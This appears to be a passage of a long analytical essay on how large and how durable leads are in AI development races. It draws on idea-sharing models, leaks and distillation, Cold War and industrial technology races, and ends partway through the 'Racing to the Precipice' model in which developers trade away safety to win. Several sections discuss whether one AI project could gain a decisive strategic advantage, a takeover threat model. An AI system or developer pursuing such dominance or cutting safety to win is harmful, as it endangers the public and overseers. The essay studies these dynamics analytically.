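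No developer in these races ever quits. When there are ten developers and the leader slacks off, the last developer is on average 30 months behind the ninth, and most companies would have closed or changed their business long before then. If eight of the ten gave up, the average lead would eventually rise from 3.3 months to six. If instead only the last developer speeds up, the same eight departures would cut the average lead from 30 months to six, because the runner-up would then be last and would speed up.

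## How does the spread of ideas change a lead?

The developers in these models react to one another's positions but, unlike real developers, never learn from one another's work. The common pool is the set of ideas that everyone can use, whoever found them, and hoarding an idea keeps it out of that pool.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a simple model of hoarding. Several projects search for ideas. When a project finds one, it either shares it in a common pool or hoards it. Nobody else can use a hoarded idea unless they find it independently, so each project can use the whole pool plus its own hoard. In a later version of the model, a project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use.

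Suppose first that no project shares its ideas, and that each one finds new ideas every year equal to 10 percent of its stock. Developer A has 1,331 ideas and developer B has 1,000. B finds 100 in the first year, 110 in the second and 121 in the third, so it reaches 1,331 after three years. When both have ten times as many ideas as they started with, A is 3,310 ahead instead of 331, but B still needs three years to reach A's level. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

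Now suppose that most ideas enter the pool, and A's hoard contains 300 more ideas than B's. The pool helps both equally, so A leads by 300 ideas. If B gains 100 ideas a year, A is three years ahead. If general progress accelerates until B gains 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put A less than four months ahead. To keep a three-year lead, A would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead.

A's lead in ideas does grow a little, because its extra ideas help it find more. Suppose A finds a share s of its new ideas in-house and takes the rest from the pool, and B does much the same. If progress becomes K times as fast, A's lead in ideas grows by a factor of K^s, so

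new time lead ≈ old time lead × K^(s − 1)

as long as the lead is small compared with the pool. The table starts from a lead of 300 ideas, or three years, and makes progress ten times as fast.

| Share of new ideas found in-house | Lead in ideas | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 3,000 | 3 years |
| 50 percent | 950 | 11 months |
| 30 percent | 600 | 7 months |
| 10 percent | 380 | 4.5 months |
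| None | 300 | 3.6 months |

### How Kokotajlo changed his mind

In 2019 Kokotajlo used the model to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued, in response to people who thought otherwise, that a company could pull far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use everyone else's public ideas as well as its own private ones, so its lead over the second-best project grows even if it makes only a small part of the world's discoveries. He imagined the top companies keeping their work private and living on investors' money for about five years. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would get far enough ahead for a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI progress was gradual and many companies took part.

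Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had shown that the lead in ideas would grow, but his conclusion required a lead in time. He now wrote that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead while the world accelerates is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might.

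He still stood by another part of the 2019 argument, which concerned leaks. Research might become ten or 100 times as fast, but he expected leaks and spying to increase much less, because companies would still consist of people. Leaks matter a great deal in the model by Gan, where the follower borrows ideas at a rate δ. If the leader advances at a speed ν and the follower's own research at a speed a, the lead settles where the leader's extra speed balances the borrowing:

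capability lead = (ν − a) ÷ δ

time lead = (1 − a/ν) ÷ δ

With the values used earlier (20 points a year for the leader, 4 for the follower's own research and δ = 1.6), the lead settles at 10 points, or six months. If both developers' research becomes ten times as fast and ideas leak at the old rate, the lead grows to 100 points, which is still six months. If ideas also leak ten times as fast, the lead stays at 10 points, which is then only 18 days.

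If ideas from outside both companies add 80 points a year to each developer's speed, the lead stays at 10 points, but the time lead falls from six months to about five weeks. A leader that stops its own leaks can therefore still lose most of its time lead if outsiders make most of the discoveries. Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that slow leaks would help the leader, but was unsure whether they would help enough to offset the effect of outside discoveries.

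### Shared luck cancels out

The same cancellation occurs in the model of pure luck. In that model, each developer's score was an independent draw, but real developers share some of their luck because they buy similar chips, train on much of the same text and read the same papers. Each score is then the sum of a shared part and a part of the developer's own. The shared part raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap between first and second.

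The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the shared part. The developers' own parts account for the remaining 1 − ρ, so their standard deviation and the average lead are both √(1 − ρ) times what they would be with no shared part. The table assumes normally distributed scores with a total standard deviation of 10 points.

| Correlation ρ | Average lead, 2 developers | Average lead, 10 developers |
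|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The average lead is about the same between two developers whose results have a correlation of 0.75 as among ten whose results are unrelated. But the lead shrinks only if sharing replaces some of the differences between developers. If shared luck is added to those differences, total variation rises and the lead in points stays the same.

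Sharing can make an existing lead last longer even though it makes new leads smaller. In the earlier random walk, where A started 10 points ahead and the developers' progress was independent, the chance that B had never caught up was 84 percent after one period and 52 percent after four. If the correlation between their progress is 0.75, random changes in the gap are half as large, so the chance is 84 percent after four periods and 52 percent after 16. This applies when both developers receive the same new ideas. If A's old ideas also leak to B, the gap closes.

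### More rivals, more ideas

Each new rival adds to the pool of shared ideas, which shortens the lead. Suppose every developer finds 100 ideas a year and shares 90 of them, and the leader has 300 more unshared ideas than the runner-up. With two developers, the runner-up gains 190 ideas a year, so the leader is 19 months ahead. With five, the runner-up gains 460 a year and the lead is eight months. With ten, it gains 910 and the lead is four months. If nobody shared anything, the lead would be three years however many rivals there were. With sharing, the lead falls more steeply than in the model of normally distributed luck, where going from two developers to ten only halved it. In practice the effect would be weaker, because rivals often find the same ideas.

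Sharing also gives developers less reason to do research, because a discovery that rivals can use at once brings little advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while their research adds to a common risk of catastrophe. Gan sets the value of speed so that three companies with secret findings put half their computing power into capability research. If they all published immediately, that share would fall to 0.06 percent. None could get ahead of the others, and each company's research would advance everyone's AI, so each would take full account of the danger it added.

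The drop is so steep partly because Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. When companies keep their findings secret, the share of computing power that goes to capability research in the model rises from 11 percent with two companies to 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four. The number of companies makes no difference when they publish immediately. Gan points out that real releases fall between these extremes. A company that publishes after a delay still has a head start during the delay, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to race.

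Borrowing can also encourage research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, discuss absorptive capacity, an idea Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced in 1989. A company has to do its own research to understand and use what others discover, so that research can become more worthwhile when others discover more. A developer that cut its research to almost nothing, as in Gan's extreme case, might soon be unable to use the papers its rivals published.

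### How ideas travel between AI developers

The most open channels are papers and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study it and build on it. These channels help leaders as well as followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the companies with the most computing power can copy the methods of companies with less, especially when those companies release their models.

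Some companies have become less willing to release model weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that Meta should release its models, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next one closed and offer open versions only eventually. Alibaba was also moving toward closed releases, while Baidu moved toward open ones after DeepSeek released the weights of its model R1. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models, so the ideas rivals can get from them are still fairly recent.

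Ideas also travel with people. According to *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), when AI specialists change employers, the resulting productivity gains are two to three times as large as those from other information-technology workers, after allowing for their numbers. The study measured companies' productivity, not the quality of their AI models. People can also pass on ideas without changing jobs. Von Hippel observed in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that engineers often need specialized, unpublished know-how, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors making similar products.

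Staff moves can help leaders as well as followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but the richest companies can also hire the best people away from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Rivals can sometimes reproduce an advance just from knowing that it works, because this saves them from exploring dead ends. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, on the view that more runners managed it once one had shown it was possible. A company cannot sell a new capability without revealing that it exists. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI explained little about how it had built o1, but several other developers released reasoning models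 within months, some built with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also train its model on a rival's outputs, a practice often called distillation. It sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this to its Claude models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that they used thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges. Fast Company Middle East describes a similar allegation that somebody sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to work out what makes it so capable.

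Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude. About 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to another model, though how much transfers depends on that model's size. R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters, or weights, at a time, scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, one with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

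Epoch AI tentatively concludes that training on a rival's outputs can give a follower several times as much capability for its computing power, a bigger boost than other ways of borrowing. But some models trained this way do well on the tests they were trained for and worse elsewhere. To develop strong reasoning, a follower's model also needs to learn from its own trial and error. Copying a rival's answers can bring a follower close to the leader, but copying alone isn't enough to overtake it.

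In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that factors other than model outputs, both legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much to how quickly Chinese companies follow American ones. She listed hacking and insiders as ways to steal models, training data and algorithmic secrets. She also said that Chinese researchers are innovative, and warned against assuming that their progress rests only on theft. The extent of theft is harder to judge than that of any other channel, because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet.

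A leader can prevent rivals from copying its model by not letting anyone use it, since rivals then have no answers to train on. But the model also earns nothing, and Kokotajlo counted this lost income among the forces that shorten the lead of a developer that hoards its models. Developers may also withhold models because of government action. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone. Axios suggested that American developers might hesitate to show their best models for fear of more government intervention.

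### How fast do secrets leak in other industries?

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly industrial information leaks, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals typically knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

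A rival that learns how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes an earlier study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a legal copy cost 65 percent as much as the original and took 70 percent as long. If a product took five years to develop and a rival began copying it on the day it went on sale, the original firm would have the market to itself for about three and a half years.

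Individual products differed widely from these averages. For half of the products, copying took either less than 40 percent as long as the original work or at least as long as it. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original work. The innovator often had know-how from years of making related products. This know-how was not in its patents and was hard for rivals to acquire. Patents gave limited protection, since rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

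Researchers have also used citations to measure how ideas spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before one firm cited another's scientific papers was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same firms. These delays are not comparable with Mansfield's, because a company may know about an idea long before citing it. His figures are closer to the AI examples, where rivals took months to learn how o1 worked and build their own reasoning models. But the AI examples are famous successes, and there may be methods that rivals have never managed to copy.

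### What does not spread

Chips do not spread the way ideas do, because two companies can use the same method at once but cannot train on the same chip at the same time. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI notes that a method that makes everyone's computing power twice as effective leaves a tenfold gap in place. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

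*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the effects of ideas and computing power on the performance of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It divides the models' test scores into the effects of computing power, progress shared by the whole field, each developer's own methods and the peculiarities of each model. Over that period, shared progress cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. But the computing power used to train the best models grew about 5,000-fold, and computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. On the study's logarithmic scale, shared progress added less than a quarter as much as computing power did.

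Proprietary methods mattered more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Some of these models had different purposes, but the variation suggests that even a company with a good method cannot always repeat its best results. The data end before most reasoning models appeared, so they may understate what new ideas have contributed since.

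A gap in chips can also be expressed as time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. At the threefold rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to reach the leader's present level through better methods alone. If its computing power also quadrupled every year, as Gan assumes, it would need about 11 months.

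The measured lag of four months for open-weight models is much shorter. Borrowed ideas and training aimed at the tests may each explain part of the difference. The strongest makers of open-weight models may also have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

Kokotajlo's correction matters less if one company makes a large share of all discoveries. He suggested that a company responsible for 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a rapid, multi-year acceleration would probably still get a decisive strategic advantage. In the earlier table, a leader with a 30 percent share keeps seven months of its original three-year lead, compared with four and a half months for a leader with 10 percent. The difference is modest, so his suggestion depends mostly on what a company could do with seven months when progress is that fast.

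Today's shares are probably lower. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A company's share of discoveries need not match its share of computing power, and Google's share of AI research could be higher than 15 percent, since many of the world's advanced chips do other work. Secrecy could also raise every company's in-house share without anyone finding more ideas. A developer that finds ten ideas a year and takes 90 from the pool finds 10 percent of its ideas itself. If its rivals published so little that the pool supplied only 23, it would find about 30 percent itself.

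## How large were the leads in earlier technology races?

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast ideas spread and on how much of the leader's advantage lies in equipment that rivals cannot copy. Earlier technology races give some idea of how this works in practice. For each race, it helps to ask separately how long the runner-up took, whether the leader or the followers worked harder, and whether the number of rivals mattered. Historians have dated a few famous races to the day, but there is much less evidence about effort and hardly any about the number of rivals.

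### Bombs, satellites and astronauts

The best-documented time leads come from the Cold War races between the United States and the Soviet Union to build weapons and reach space. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six of these races. The table covers four of them and gives two ways of counting the lead for the hydrogen bomb and crewed spaceflight.

| Achievement | First | Second | Time lead | Third |
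|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting a partial design | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Hydrogen bomb, full design | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
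| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 23 days | China, 2003 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, February 1962 | 10 months | China, 2003 |

The Soviet bomb of 1953 got part of its energy from fusion, but Bostrom treats the 1955 bomb as the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb. The American lead was nine months if the 1953 bomb counts and three years if it doesn't. For long-range missiles, the choice of milestone changes who led. Bostrom compares the dates when each country deployed a missile, which puts the United States four months ahead. But the Soviet Union had flown one in August 1957, 15 months before the first full-range American flight.

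The sixth race on Bostrom's list was to build missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, and the United States won it by five years. The six leads average 26 months by his figures, and he concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. With only six cases, the true average could be anywhere from about 13 to 70 months if leads follow an exponential distribution. Even that range is too narrow, because the same two countries competed in every race.

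Leads in much older technologies lasted far longer. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than 2,000 years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about 1,100 years after the Chinese. Bostrom thinks leads have shortened as knowledge has spread faster. He doubts that they will disappear, since one project will always happen to have better staff or better ideas.

The size of the lead was largely unrelated to the gap between second and third place. Britain tested a fission bomb three years after the Soviet Union, but China sent its first astronaut into space 42 years after the United States did. In crewed spaceflight, the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead of the United States, while both were decades ahead of every other country.

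The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not come to dominate the world. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a new technology usually spreads across the world, or at least across a wartime coalition, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. Readers disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world by using its bombs at once. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

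### Late starts, spies and missing ideas

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans mainly because it started three years later. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested a bomb 35 months later. The Soviet Union had a small program during the war, but Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet test came 48 months after that order. The later start therefore accounts for 36 months of the 49-month lead, and slower work accounts for the other 13.

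Without spies, the Soviet Union would have taken longer to build its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved one or two years, so without it the American lead might have been five or six years. Even with knowledge from Los Alamos, building a bomb took years. British scientists had worked there too, and Britain still took almost six years from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test.

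The hydrogen bomb race had a more even start, since both governments ordered all-out work in early 1950. American physicists found the two-stage design that worked in early 1951 and tested it about 20 months later. Soviet physicists found it in the spring of 1954, apparently with little help from spies, and also needed about 20 months to build and test a bomb. Almost all of the three-year American lead came from finding the design sooner. In the meantime, the Soviet physicists had been working on a different design, which they tested in 1953. Bostrom observes that a project on a worse path may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely.

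Imitation cannot explain the shortest leads, because nobody can copy a satellite and its rocket in four months. The American and Soviet governments had announced their satellite plans within a week of each other in the summer of 1955. The United States could easily have been first in crewed spaceflight. American engineers used a launch in March 1961 for an extra uncrewed test of the rocket. If Alan Shepard had been on board, he would have reached space almost three weeks before Yuri Gagarin.

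In these four races, leads of several years arose because the trailing country started late or lacked a necessary idea. When both countries started at about the same time and already knew roughly what to build, they finished within months of each other. This fits the earlier calculation, in which developers that all need the same minimum time finish close together.

A lead in one project did not guarantee a lead in the next. The United States was first to test a fission bomb and a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was first to put a satellite and a person into orbit, and the United States was first to land people on the Moon. The order also changed among the countries that followed. France tested a fission bomb four years before China, but China tested a hydrogen bomb a year before France because it took less than three years to get from one to the other, while France took more than eight.

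Both sides sped up when a rival caught up or overtook them, as the Soviet Union did with its order of August 1945. The United States stepped up its work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly, and NASA's budget grew more than tenfold between 1960 and 1966. This pattern resembles the theoretical races in which both players work hardest when they are level.

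Governments and scientists were reacting to what they believed about their rivals, which was often wrong. *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, as saying that scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they believed "they were racing Hitler". But by mid-1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war. The CIA later underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 it judged that the Soviets would most probably get their first bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one eight weeks after that estimate.

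### Did leaders or followers innovate more?

Disk drive makers compete to store more data in the same space, so it is fairly easy to see who is ahead. Lerner (1997) chose the industry for this reason in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*. He found that firms behind the leader innovated more, as the replacement effect predicts. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when many firms were entering the market. Lerner suggests that in both cases firms may have paid less attention to one another.

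Studies of other industries have had similar results. Khanna (1995), in *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*, studied how often firms brought out new mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites this study, Lerner's, and a 2004 study by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft as evidence that firms try to catch up when they are behind. Challengers had more incentive to innovate than firms defending a position.

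However, a follower that innovates more than the leader isn't necessarily trying harder. It can copy what the leader has already done, so it may bring out more improvements for the same effort. Innovating more often also doesn't guarantee that the follower will overtake the leader. If it improves its drives twice as often but each improvement is half as large, the gap stays the same.

Other research on disk drives suggests that followers get their best chance when the technology changes. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) studied why established manufacturers innovated more slowly than entrants between 1981 and 1998, using a model to measure how much the replacement effect, pre-emption and cost differences each affected their timing. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers 1977 to 1997, finds that small firms sold their inventions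 themselves when they pioneered a new generation of drives. In mature generations they licensed their inventions to others, and the leaders tended to stay in front.

It is not clear that drug companies race at all. If they did, a company would probably spend more on a type of drug when its rivals did. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested this with internal records from ten large drug companies, covering individual research programs over more than 17 years. Spending on similar programs was only very weakly correlated across companies, and the correlation did not hold up once they accounted for new scientific opportunities. They found no correlation between changes in different companies' spending. A company's spending was much more closely tied to its own past spending.

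Cockburn and Henderson found that the productivity of a drug company's research rose with its rivals' success, and they took this as evidence that ideas spread between companies. The finding does not suggest a winner-take-all race, in which each discovery would use up part of a fixed stock of prizes and make rivals' research less productive. They looked only at the search for promising drugs, and competition may be different in clinical trials. They also warned that the results do not rule out strategic behavior, because almost any pattern of spending fits some theory of races.

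The contrast with disk drives may be due to how much firms could see of their rivals' work and how quickly they could respond. A disk-drive maker could buy a rival's new product and measure it. Drug companies keep much of their early research secret, and they need time to hire scientists for a new program or move them from an old one. AI developers can test one another's released models within hours, which makes them more like disk-drive makers, but they need much longer to build a data center.

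### What happens to the loser?

Whether a small lead lasts depends partly on what the runner-up does after losing. In *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, Thompson (2020) describes how he and Jeffrey Kuhn identified races between companies. The US patent office keeps applications secret for a time, so two companies can apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other's applications. According to MIT Sloan (2020), where Thompson works, they found that 10 percent of patents were in such races. The share was 16 percent in computing, 13 percent in communications and 5 percent in biotechnology.

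In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (2017), Thompson and Kuhn compare companies that narrowly won a patent race with companies that narrowly lost. Winners did 14 percent more follow-up research, and losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. Better companies may win more often, but two companies that file at almost the same time should be alike on average, so these later differences are probably a result of who won. A lead of a few days can therefore grow into a lasting one.

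In *Beyond the finish line*, Hong (2024) argues the opposite, that managers' own concerns drive a company to innovate more after losing a patent race than after winning one. The two findings may be compatible, because Thompson and Kuhn followed research that built on the disputed invention, while Hong was interested in innovation by the company as a whole. A company that loses may drop the disputed invention and work harder on others.

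Losing a patent race does unusual harm, because the winner gets a legal right to exclude the loser. Scientists who lose a race to publish a discovery can still publish. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to work out the structures of proteins and similar molecules. Teams that lost got less attention, but they were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. AI developers are more like these scientists than like patent racers, so a narrow defeat is less likely to force one of them to quit than it would be in a patent race.

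### Inventions made twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of people making the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that discoveries made by only one person or group are the exception. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) applies this argument to famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. According to the US Supreme Court, four inventors came up with the telegraph almost simultaneously. Thomas Edison was forced into court over the light bulb because Joseph Swan in England and the Americans William Sawyer and Albon Man also had viable claims to it.

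If Lemley is right, the typical lead in invention is short, because inventors respond to the same demand, build on the same earlier work, and a newly cheap material can make an invention possible for all of them at once. He also cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that simultaneous invention became more common as more people gained access to knowledge. This is one of the few suggestions in this literature that having more competitors makes a race closer.

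Howells and Katznelson (2011), in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"*, say that Lemley got the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt's steam engine and other cases. Lemley replies in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that all of these inventors made important but incremental contributions, often at about the same time as lesser-known rivals. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the same invention. Edison's bamboo filament was better than Sawyer and Man's carbonized paper, so one can describe Edison as either the first person to make a good light bulb or a late improver of an existing one.

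The phrase "at about the same time" can also cover gaps of very different lengths. Walter Hunt built a sewing machine about ten years before Elias Howe, whom the Supreme Court honored as its inventor. Robert Fulton patented his steamboat decades after other claimants. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) mentions thousands of independent discoveries, some almost simultaneous and others years apart. A scientist who repeated a forgotten discovery was not in a close race with the first discoverer. Lists of multiple discoveries therefore show that rivals usually exist, but they are a poor guide to how far behind the rivals were.

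A list of 148 double discoveries cannot show what share of all discoveries are double, because nobody counted the single ones in the same way. Thompson and Kuhn started from all patents and found that nine out of ten were not in a race. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Thompson and Kuhn counted only rivals who applied during the period of secrecy, and most patents are for minor inventions that few people are looking for. Even so, the difference is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from famous examples.

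### The races that left no record

People remember races that were close or dramatic, which makes leads look shorter than they were. Suppose leads follow an exponential distribution with an average of 24 months, but historians write about a race only if the runner-up finished within 24 months of the winner. They would miss 37 percent of races, and the leads in the races they covered would average 10 months.

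Rivals that give up distort the record in the other direction. Suppose that when one company finishes, a second is six months from finishing and a third is three years away. If the second quits on hearing the news and the third carries on, the record will show a three-year lead. If both quit, it will show an invention with no competitors. Thompson and Kuhn's finding that losers often abandon their inventions suggests that this happens often.

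The race to the Moon does not fit in Bostrom's table because the lead has no end date. The Soviet Union abandoned its attempt to land people there in the 1970s after its rocket had failed four times, and no second country has landed anyone there in the more than 50 years since. Including this race would have made the average lead far longer. The table also omits Germany, the rival that the Manhattan Project's scientists feared most. Because the table lists only countries that succeeded, it cannot show how far the German project had got.

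Secrecy can hide who is leading a race as well as who is behind. Academic researchers published two of the main ideas behind modern encryption in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers working for the British government had known both since the early 1970s, but this became public only later. Anyone who measured the lead from published work at the time would have named the wrong leader. Bostrom thinks AI may resemble such mathematical discoveries more than it resembles bombs, because the discoveries need no new factories or launch sites. That was more plausible in 2014 than it is today, because training a leading model now takes a huge data center.

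Researchers also choose which industries to study. Lerner picked disk drives because he expected to find racing there, so his results probably overstate how strongly firms react in general. Cockburn and Henderson likewise chose an industry that people often cited as a prime example of racing, which makes it more surprising that they found little sign of it.

### Did the number of rivals matter?

The fullest evidence on how more competition affects a race comes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated each project's potential, meaning how often others would be expected to cite the structure, using details scientists would have known before starting, such as how many papers already existed on the protein. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects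 at the 10th.

The promising projects were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, an increase of 60 percent. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality was measured objectively, by how precisely each structure fits the experimental data.

Promising proteins might be harder to study, so more rivals may not be the cause of the lower quality. Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, which made little difference. They also found that quality fell less as potential rose among publicly funded groups whose job was to add a wide variety of structures to the archive, and who cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment, they randomly varied how much competition scientists thought they faced. Scientists who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

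This is good evidence that scientists speed up when they expect competition. It is more consistent with the programming contests, in which strong contestants worked harder against more rivals, than with the drug companies. But it doesn't explain the lead, because the gap between first and second changes only if some teams speed up more than others, and Hill and Stein compared projects with one another rather than winners with losers.

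Lerner found that trailing firms still innovated more than leaders when many other firms were entering, but by a smaller margin. Having many entrants could lengthen the lead, since followers would be trying less hard to catch up, or shorten it, since one of the entrants might get lucky.

The state projects also don't show how the number of rivals affects the lead. At least four countries worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the winner's lead was four years. Only two tried to send people into space around 1960, and the lead was 23 days. The longer lead in the bomb race can't be attributed to the number of rivals, because the war ruined some of the competitors and the Soviet Union started work on its bomb late.

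The early car industry shows that one company can dominate an industry with many competitors. Lemley cites an estimate that the United States had more than 150 car companies in the 1910s, and Ford became by far the largest. Ford led in production and sales, and its cars were cheap because it had found a better way to make them, but other companies built faster and more comfortable cars.

Bostrom thinks a specific technological goal seldom has more than a handful of serious competitors. Thousands of people design T-shirts, but when he was writing, Nvidia and AMD made nearly all the advanced graphics chips. If he is right, there are few historical cases for comparing a race of three with a race of 30.

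Few studies have examined real innovation races. Hill and Stein name only three notable earlier ones, by Cockburn and Henderson, by Lerner, and by Thompson and Kuhn. None measured how the gap between first and second place changes with the number of competitors.

Testing whether the number of rivals affects the lead would require many races. Suppose that going from two developers to ten halves the average lead, as it does with normally distributed luck, and that individual leads vary as much as exponentially distributed ones. A researcher would then need about 33 races with two developers and 33 with ten to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The number of developers would also have to vary for reasons unrelated to how difficult or valuable the goal was. There are six races from the Cold War, all between the same two countries. The Protein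 Data Bank is more promising because it contains thousands of similar projects and records when competing teams submitted their results.

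## Can cutting safety work change who wins?

When the scientists in Hill and Stein's survey expected more competition, they planned to save time by doing fewer checks. AI developers could likewise test a model less thoroughly, or release it before they understand its faults. Even a developer that can't afford to hire more people or rent more chips can speed up this way. Whether it can then overtake a more capable rival depends on how the rival responds.

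### A follower that undercuts the leader

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race among n developers to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

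A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the developer does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a developer's score, so when μ is large, capability matters much more than giving up precautions.

Suppose that all capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5, and developer A is 0.2 points more capable than developer B. If A takes full precautions, B can win with any safety level below 0.8. Winning is worth almost 0.8 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.5, so B cuts its precautions and overtakes A. A can then retake the lead by cutting its own safety slightly, and B can respond the same way. They stop when A's safety reaches 0.4, because B would need a safety level below 0.2 to win, and that win would be worth less to B than the 0.5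 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets from A's victory.

The same reasoning works for any lead Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can win only with safety below s − Δ, which is worthwhile only if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

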